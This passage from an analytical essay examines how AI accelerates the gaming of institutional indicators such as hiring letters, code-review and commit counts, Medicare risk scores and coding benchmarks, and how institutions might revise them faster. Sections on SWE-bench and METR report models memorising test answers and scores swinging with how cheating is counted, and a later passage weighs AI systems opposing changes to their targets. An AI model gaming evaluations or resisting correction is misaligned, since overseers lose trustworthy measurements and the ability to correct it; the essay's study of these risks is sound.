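Developers can game a target like this, for instance by splitting one change into several small ones, but He and colleagues found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The timing is also evidence against gaming: output barely changed when the company announced the target, but rose when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

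Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. A manager who credited AI with the whole increase would therefore overestimate its effect, even though the extra pull requests contained real work.

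Merged pull requests also became less likely to have been reviewed by a person. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% before the target to 68% by the end, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up for this, increasing their coverage from 19% to 84%.

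The company thus responded within months and kept changes moving, but a merged pull request no longer guaranteed what it once had. Quality did not suddenly collapse. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after merging an AI-written change. These checks would miss many problems that develop slowly, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

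Evidence from public projects is mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations with AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active people may account for it. The human review rate for the most heavily automated contributors fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024.

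Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI from lines of code to finished products. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows developers' activity after they adopted successive generations of AI tools, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

| Measure | Multiple |
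|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%, so the number of releases per commit fell by more than half. This can happen without anyone gaming the metric. AI speeds up coding, but people still have to review the changes and launch the product, and Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to those bottlenecks. A company that paid bonuses for commits would be rewarding a step that now takes much less work.

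This indicator is easier to repair than an application letter, because a company can count releases instead of commits. But releases come later and less often, and usually depend on a whole team, so they are less informative about one developer. People could also start inflating release counts. Since mid-2025 developers have launched more new apps in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch has not risen in any of them. Either many of the new apps are poor or users need longer to find them, and the data can't show which.

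### Tests of AI models

Organisations that test AI models can revise their indicators unusually quickly because they don't need a new law or a public consultation to withdraw a test. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people had screened for faults, with automatic tests to check whether a model's solution worked. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 and recommended a harder alternative, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

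Such a test can lose its value because models really have become good at the work, which Meyer and Gupta call positive learning. The remedy is harder problems. Much of the long rise in coding scores probably reflects real skill.

OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the test problems during training, so they could remember a solution instead of working it out. That counts as gaming even if no developer intended it. Harder problems don't help if the answers are public, so the test needs new problems that AI developers can't see in advance.

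The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the full set, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the tests might score only about 84%, plus any faulty problems she passed by luck. A model could score higher by remembering what the tests required, so a higher score near the top of the scale may reflect better memory. The faults mattered less in 2024, when models failed many problems because they lacked skill.

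METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much gaming alone can change a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 it estimated this model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Publishing all three estimates was quick and honest, but a government that wanted to regulate models above 50 hours would not know whether to include this one.

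These cases suggest that speed and expertise are not enough to keep an indicator useful. OpenAI's second choice lasted about five months, and each change makes new models harder to compare with old ones. OpenAI is also not neutral, since it sells models that the tests rank. But AI tests lose their usefulness faster than most social indicators, because the models improve several times a year and their developers compete for the top score. Real improvement is unlikely to make a school exam or a hospital's waiting time lose its usefulness as an indicator that quickly.

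### Which responses restored the indicator?

Few institutions have recovered a useful indicator after AI inflated the old one. Employers largely stopped relying on letters, OpenAI dropped two benchmarks, and NIH and arXiv limited access. Medicare's new model may have corrected some of the inflation that people had caused, but its effect on AI-assisted coding is unknown. Survey researchers had more success, replacing failed attention checks within about a year. Demirer and colleagues show that companies that count commits could also recover a useful indicator by counting releases instead, but not that any have done so.

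AI is furthest ahead where an indicator depended on writing taking effort. Letters, polished papers and long applications were informative partly because they were hard to write, and chatbots remove most of that effort. Indicators based on results have lasted better so far. An employer can still see whether a freelancer finished the job, and a software company whether anyone uses its product. But these results arrive too late to help with the original choice, which is why employers wanted letters.

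The lags are shorter than the four years or more that institutions usually needed to introduce a new indicator before AI, but this comparison is too favourable to today's institutions. The older figures mostly measure how long it took to replace an indicator, while most of the recent responses only dropped one or limited access to it. Chatbots have also been widely available for less than four years, so a response that takes six years can't appear in the record yet.

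| Indicator | Evidence of lost value | Response | Lag | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application letters | Weight in hiring fell from late 2022 | Employers relied more on reputation | Months | Able newcomers are harder to identify | Mostly dropped |
| Polished scientific writing | Link with quality reversed in AI-assisted papers by June 2024 | No general replacement | Over 2 years so far | Reviewers spend time on weak papers | Not restored |
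| Applications to NIH | Over 40 from one researcher in a round, by July 2025 | Cap and ban on AI-written applications, September 2025 | 10 weeks from notice | Limits prolific researchers; risk of false accusations | Rationed |
| Review and position papers on arXiv | Hundreds of review articles, by October 2025 | Peer review required first, October 2025 | Start of flood unknown | Slower publication | Rationed |
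| Medicare risk scores | About 20% too high in 2024, mainly from human coding | New model, 2024–2026 | Almost 3 years from proposal | Payments partly under the old model until 2026 | Partly restored; effect on AI coding unknown |
| Merged pull requests | Human review fell from 89% to 68% by April 2026 | AI review | Months | Less human scrutiny | Not restored |
| Commits | Up 180%, with releases up 30%, by 2026 | Companies could count releases or use | No general change yet | Later and less frequent data | Could be restored |
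| SWE-bench Verified | Audit published in February 2026 | Withdrawn the same month | 18 months after launch | Old scores are harder to compare | Dropped |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI no longer recommended it by July 2026 | Recommendation withdrawn | 5 months after recommendation | Another break in comparisons | Dropped |
| METR time horizon | 11.3 to over 270 hours for one model, June 2026 | METR published all the values | None | No single figure to act on | Not restored |

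## Can institutions use AI to revise faster?

The sceptics' best argument is that institutions can use the same AI as the people who game their indicators. An exam regulator also has two advantages over the schools. It sees every school's results, and it can change the rules. If AI speeds up revision as much as it speeds up gaming, indicators stay informative for the same share of the time as before.

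Carl Shulman made a version of this argument when he predicted that people would use fairly well-aligned AI to undo the damage from bad proxies. SoerenMind, another commenter on Christiano's 2019 post, pointed out that a system that is only somewhat aligned may pursue the wrong thing when people ask it for a solution, so people would have to check its work. But if they can check it well enough to catch this, supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway. An exam regulator that asks AI to design a better exam has the same problem, since someone still has to judge whether the new exam is better.

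Rohin Shah somewhat expected people to solve the problem of easily measured goals by default. Christiano's scenario seemed to him to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, but people could use AI to reason better. For example, an official who can't read reports on 10,000 schools could use AI to find the schools whose marks and inspection results disagree. Both men were making predictions, and evidence about what institutions can do with AI is only starting to appear.

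### Searching rules for loopholes

Schneier, who warned that AI would find tax loopholes faster than legislatures could close them, suggested in the Belfer Center report that AI could also search bills for loopholes before they become law. Legislators, journalists or campaigners could run the search and publish what they found. He thought this would eventually favour the defenders, although older laws would remain exposed in the meantime.

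Schneier acknowledged that finding a loophole doesn't close it. The American tax law of 2017 shows two ways his remedy could fail. Congress passed the law in such a hurry that parts of it were still handwritten, so there would have been no time to fix any loopholes AI found. AI could also have found the law's special tax breaks for particular industries, but their sponsors had put them there on purpose.

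Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested how well language models understand such schemes. They reconstructed 36 real American schemes for reducing tax, two of which exploited faulty wording in the 2017 law. For each one, they wrote a version with one step changed so that it could not work. They asked the models whether each broken version was "viable", meaning that a taxpayer could at least make a reasonable legal case for it. An expert would have rejected all 36. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20.

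The models rejected every broken version when asked the stricter question of whether it was legally correct. This is weak evidence of their skill, because the researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until all three models rejected them.

Accepting schemes that don't work is a serious weakness, because most ideas for a loophole fail. Suppose AI produces 1,000 ideas, of which 20 would work. A second model accepts all 20 and a third of the rest, the rate at which o3 accepted broken schemes. It passes on 347 ideas, of which only 6% are real loopholes. A tax lawyer who needs three hours to check each one would spend more than 1,000 hours on them.

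Tax advisers get the same false alarms, but they need only one good scheme, while the tax authority wants to find them all. Advisers can also use a scheme that would fail in court, because under American law a reasonable basis can protect the client from penalties, and the client may never be audited.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues called the models "generally mediocre but with occasional flashes of brilliance". For example, an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, invented a scheme that the researchers believe is new. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but tax advisers can use them too.

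Another approach is to translate the law into formal rules and have software explore what the rules permit. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that exposed a loophole in one case study. The main obstacle was the translation, which even larger language models did not do well enough.

The British government already uses AI to check its own schemes for fraud risks. Officials upload documents about a scheme, such as a new grant, to a tool described in the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*. A language model, GPT-5.2, uses seven guidance documents by fraud experts to list ways to defraud the scheme, including who might do it, how, and with what result. A specialist then corrects the draft. By May 2026 the tool had 143 users and could produce up to 1,000 assessments a year.

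According to the OECD, early tests suggest the tool could cut the time needed to identify fraud risks by up to 80%. There are no published figures on how many risks it misses. If every department uses the same model and the same seven documents, they may all overlook the same weakness.

The OECD also credits the tool, almost certainly wrongly, with recovering £480 million in the year to April 2025. The tool analyses policies, not payments, and Euronews (2025) reported in September that the government was just launching it. The money came from a broader high-tech drive against fraud, and more than a third of it was from pandemic grants and loans.

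### Medicare's faster audits

Medicare has tried to speed up detection on a large scale. Many private insurers have hired consultants to search medical charts for more diagnoses to bill, according to HealthLeaders. Medicare's audits check whether patients' records support the diagnoses. In May 2025 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, acknowledged that its audits were several years behind (CMS 2025). The last audits that recovered a significant amount covered payments for 2007. CMS planned to finish the audits for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026, with more staff and with software that flags unsupported diagnoses.

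In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down a 2023 rule on these audits. The ruling weakened CMS's authority to extrapolate from a sample to all of an insurer's members, Healthcare Dive reports. If CMS checked 200 of an insurer's 100,000 members and found an average overpayment of $250, it could recover $25 million with extrapolation but only $50,000 without it. Even if software let CMS check ten times as many members, it would recover only $500,000 without extrapolation.

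CMS went back to an older method and kept most of its plan, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. But AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans* gives February 2026 as the earliest start for audits of 2020 payments, around the time CMS had hoped to finish the audits for every year up to 2024. The delay had some value, since insurers should be able to challenge a method that could cost them billions of dollars. But it shows that faster detection achieves little if the institution can't act on what it finds.

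### Which steps can AI shorten?

A revision has up to seven steps: detecting that an indicator has failed, diagnosing why, designing a replacement, consulting the people affected, adopting the new rule, phasing it in and rebuilding a series of comparable figures.

AI helps most with detection, because software can compare millions of records. It can also suggest diagnoses, but a shallow diagnosis leads to a shallow repair. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, reworded loopholes got past the patches. A reliable diagnosis may also need data that don't exist yet. Researchers who want to know whether job training raised people's earnings over five years have to wait five years. AI can predict those earnings sooner, but the prediction is another proxy.

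John Maxwell, another commenter on Christiano's post, suggested using machine learning to design metrics. If AI is good at trying many things and keeping what works, people could use it to try many measurements and keep those that generalise best. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, added that human values may combine easily measured goals with complex models of the world. If so, proxies with a similar structure could represent what people really care about, though he stressed that he didn't know.

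The job-training record suggests a limit to this, because data collected before an indicator carries rewards can't show how people will game it. An institution could partly overcome this limit by having AI agents try to game a draft indicator. Correlated behaviour would help here, because if schools will use the same models as the ministry, a trial with those models should reveal many of the tricks the schools will find.

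AI can do less to speed up the next three steps: consultation, adoption and phasing in. It can sort the responses to a consultation, but schools and hospitals still need time to work out how a change would affect them. Adopting the change may require a vote in parliament, and a court may later overturn it. Phasing it in takes time because teachers have to learn a new syllabus and insurers have to adjust their prices. Institutions can shorten some of these steps without AI, for instance by consulting on a fixed annual timetable, as Medicare does for its payment rates.

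The last step, rebuilding comparable figures, comes after the replacement is in force, so it doesn't count towards the revision lag. AI could re-mark ten years of old exam scripts under a new mark scheme. But those pupils prepared for the old exam, so the new marks would not show how well they would have done if they had prepared for the new one.

The following table divides a three-year lag into steps. The durations are invented, and AI makes the first three steps ten times as fast.

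| Step | Years without AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Diagnose | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Design | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Consult | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adopt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Phase in | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.92 |

With a gaming time of three months, the indicator's informative share rises from about 8% to about 12%. Making the first three steps instantaneous would still leave it at about 12%. If the institution also halved the time for the other three steps, the share would reach 20%.

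The same improvement helps more where gaming is slow, so AI-assisted revision helps most with indicators that were already fairly durable. If schools take three years to game an exam, cutting the lag from 3 years to 1.92 raises the share from 50% to 61%.

An institution could do better by consulting on a stock of replacement indicators in advance. If it then needed only 0.1 years to detect gaming and switch, the share would be 71% even with a gaming time of three months. But it would use up almost three indicators a year, and hardly any two years would be comparable. NIH and arXiv could act quickly because they limited submissions, which required no new indicator.

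### Clarke's five obstacles

These calculations assume that an institution wants to replace a failed indicator and is able to. Clarke describes five obstacles that might prevent it from doing so, even if AI did its part of the work perfectly.

Short-term incentives are a problem mainly for someone who acts alone, like a police chief who gives up a flattering figure. A government that changes the figure for every force on the same day puts none of them at a disadvantage. This doesn't work where nobody has authority over all the competitors, as when countries use low taxes to compete for companies.

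Shah also doubted that one of Clarke's examples, police software biased against people of colour, was a case of short-term thinking. Shah suggested that people might, on reflection, prefer less crime and a biased algorithm to more crime and biased officers. Clarke called this a good point, but replied that choosing the algorithm might make it harder to remove later.

AI helps less against regulatory capture. Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the American government in 2019, when it faced new regulation, according to Clarke. AI could help a small campaign group analyse a bill as thoroughly as a large company does. But lack of analysis wasn't the obstacle at Medicare, where officials knew that private insurers' risk scores were too high and had the power to cut them further, but didn't. A better defence is an automatic correction, such as the yearly adjustment of exam grade boundaries.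 Lobbyists then have to get a rule changed, which is usually harder than preventing a change.

Independent measurement can reduce the third obstacle, ambiguity, by giving critics of a failing system their own figures. Clarke reports that New York's recorded crime was down 80% one year under CompStat, whereas officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. A gap that large is hard to dismiss. AI helps institutions most by finding such gaps, provided it has data that the gaming hasn't affected.

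Clarke compares dependency on AI to dependency on electricity. If research showed that electricity was making the future worse, he would expect people to modify the network and attack the research, but not to give up electricity. The comparison also suggests the best reply, which is that a ministry can change an AI system's target without switching the system off, just as countries have changed how they generate electricity without giving it up. The ministry would still need people who can tell whether the new target is working, which is a reason for examiners to keep marking some scripts by hand even when AI is cheaper.

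Opposition by AI systems is the hardest obstacle to judge because there is little evidence about it. An institution can reduce the danger by using systems with narrow jobs and by keeping any system that pursues a target away from decisions about that target. Shah expected AI systems to remain divided into modules like this. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed, arguing that companies and governments have strong reasons to build general systems that plan far ahead, because each owner benefits in the short term while everyone shares the risk.

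Clarke was unsure whether faster change helps or hurts. If climate change had happened more quickly, people might have taken it seriously sooner, so rapid failures could provide useful warnings. But they also leave less time to respond. He leaned towards thinking faster progress is worse, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed. He therefore wanted societies to prepare by setting up institutions that would respond well to warnings.

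### Would institutions still want to correct course?

A deeper problem is that institutions may lose their reasons to serve people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills most of these roles, people lose much of their influence, even without a sudden takeover. The loss can also spread, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture.

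For indicators, the argument depends on who suffers when one fails. If exam results rise while pupils learn less, employers eventually complain that school leavers can't do the work, and the government collects less tax from poorly paid workers. Both have reason to want a better exam. If AI did most of the work and provided most of the tax revenue, a misleading exam would do them very little harm. Faster revision tools would not help, because nobody with power would be in a hurry to use them.

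The best reply is that people can have political influence without being economically necessary. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet governments pay close attention to them because they vote. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom expect to retire, so their influence doesn't show how a government would treat a population it didn't need.

The argument also depends on AI replacing most human labour, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would take decades if it happened at all. It therefore gives little reason to expect today's exam regulators to stop caring about exams, but a stronger reason to write regular revision into law while institutions still depend on people.

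### Responses that don't depend on speed

An institution that can't revise a metric as fast as others game it may be able to avoid having to keep up. The bank in Zrnic and colleagues' model could recover much of its loss by choosing a rule that withstands gaming, even if it updated the rule slowly. Five other responses also work without frequent revision, though each has a drawback.

Random audits check the real condition behind an indicator, so they can catch a new form of manipulation as easily as an old one. Suppose a hospital can gain £100,000 by altering its records, and an audit would certainly expose this. If auditors visit 5% of hospitals, the hospital should expect to profit unless the fine exceeds £1.9 million on top of repaying the gain. If they visit 20%, a fine of £400,000 is enough. Low audit rates save money but are unfair, because one hospital pays a very large fine for something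 19 others got away with. Large fines also make an auditor's mistakes more harmful.

Institutions could also keep the measure secret. Exams already do this in part, since pupils know the syllabus but not the questions. Hiding the whole measure would be harder to defend, because a school can't improve or appeal effectively if it doesn't know what it is judged on. Secrecy also favours anyone with inside information. The secret may not last either, because software could work out what the ratings depend on by comparing many schools' published ratings with their records.

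A ministry can instead publish a list of measures and choose a few at random each year. If it uses 3 out of 12, a school that games one of them benefits only a quarter of the time. But results would be harder to compare from year to year, because two consecutive years would have no measure in common 38% of the time. Keeping one measure permanently would solve that but give schools a fixed target again.

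Weaker rewards make gaming less worthwhile, especially if it is expensive to start. Suppose a scheme costs a school £50,000 to set up and raises its score by 5 points. The school profits only if each point is worth more than £10,000. If AI cuts the set-up cost to £5,000, the ministry has to keep the reward below £1,000 a point to make the scheme unprofitable. Rewards that small may no longer encourage honest improvement, and pupils in bad schools may wait longer for anyone to act. In the job-training programme, small bonuses didn't prevent gaming because managers also cared about their reputations.

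Finally, an institution can rely more on human judgement. An inspector who spends two days in a school can notice things that no indicator covers, and the school has no formula to optimise for. But inspectors differ in how strict they are, which is unfair to some schools and makes comparisons between years less reliable. If inspectors let AI write their reports, a school could also predict the results more easily by running the same model on its own documents, then edit the documents until the output was favourable.

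Human judgement takes less time if the indicator only determines which schools inspectors visit, and the inspectors decide what happens next. A low score then leads to a conversation instead of a closure, so schools have less reason to game it. But a school can still avoid inspection by gaming its score, so the ministry would also have to visit some high-scoring schools at random.
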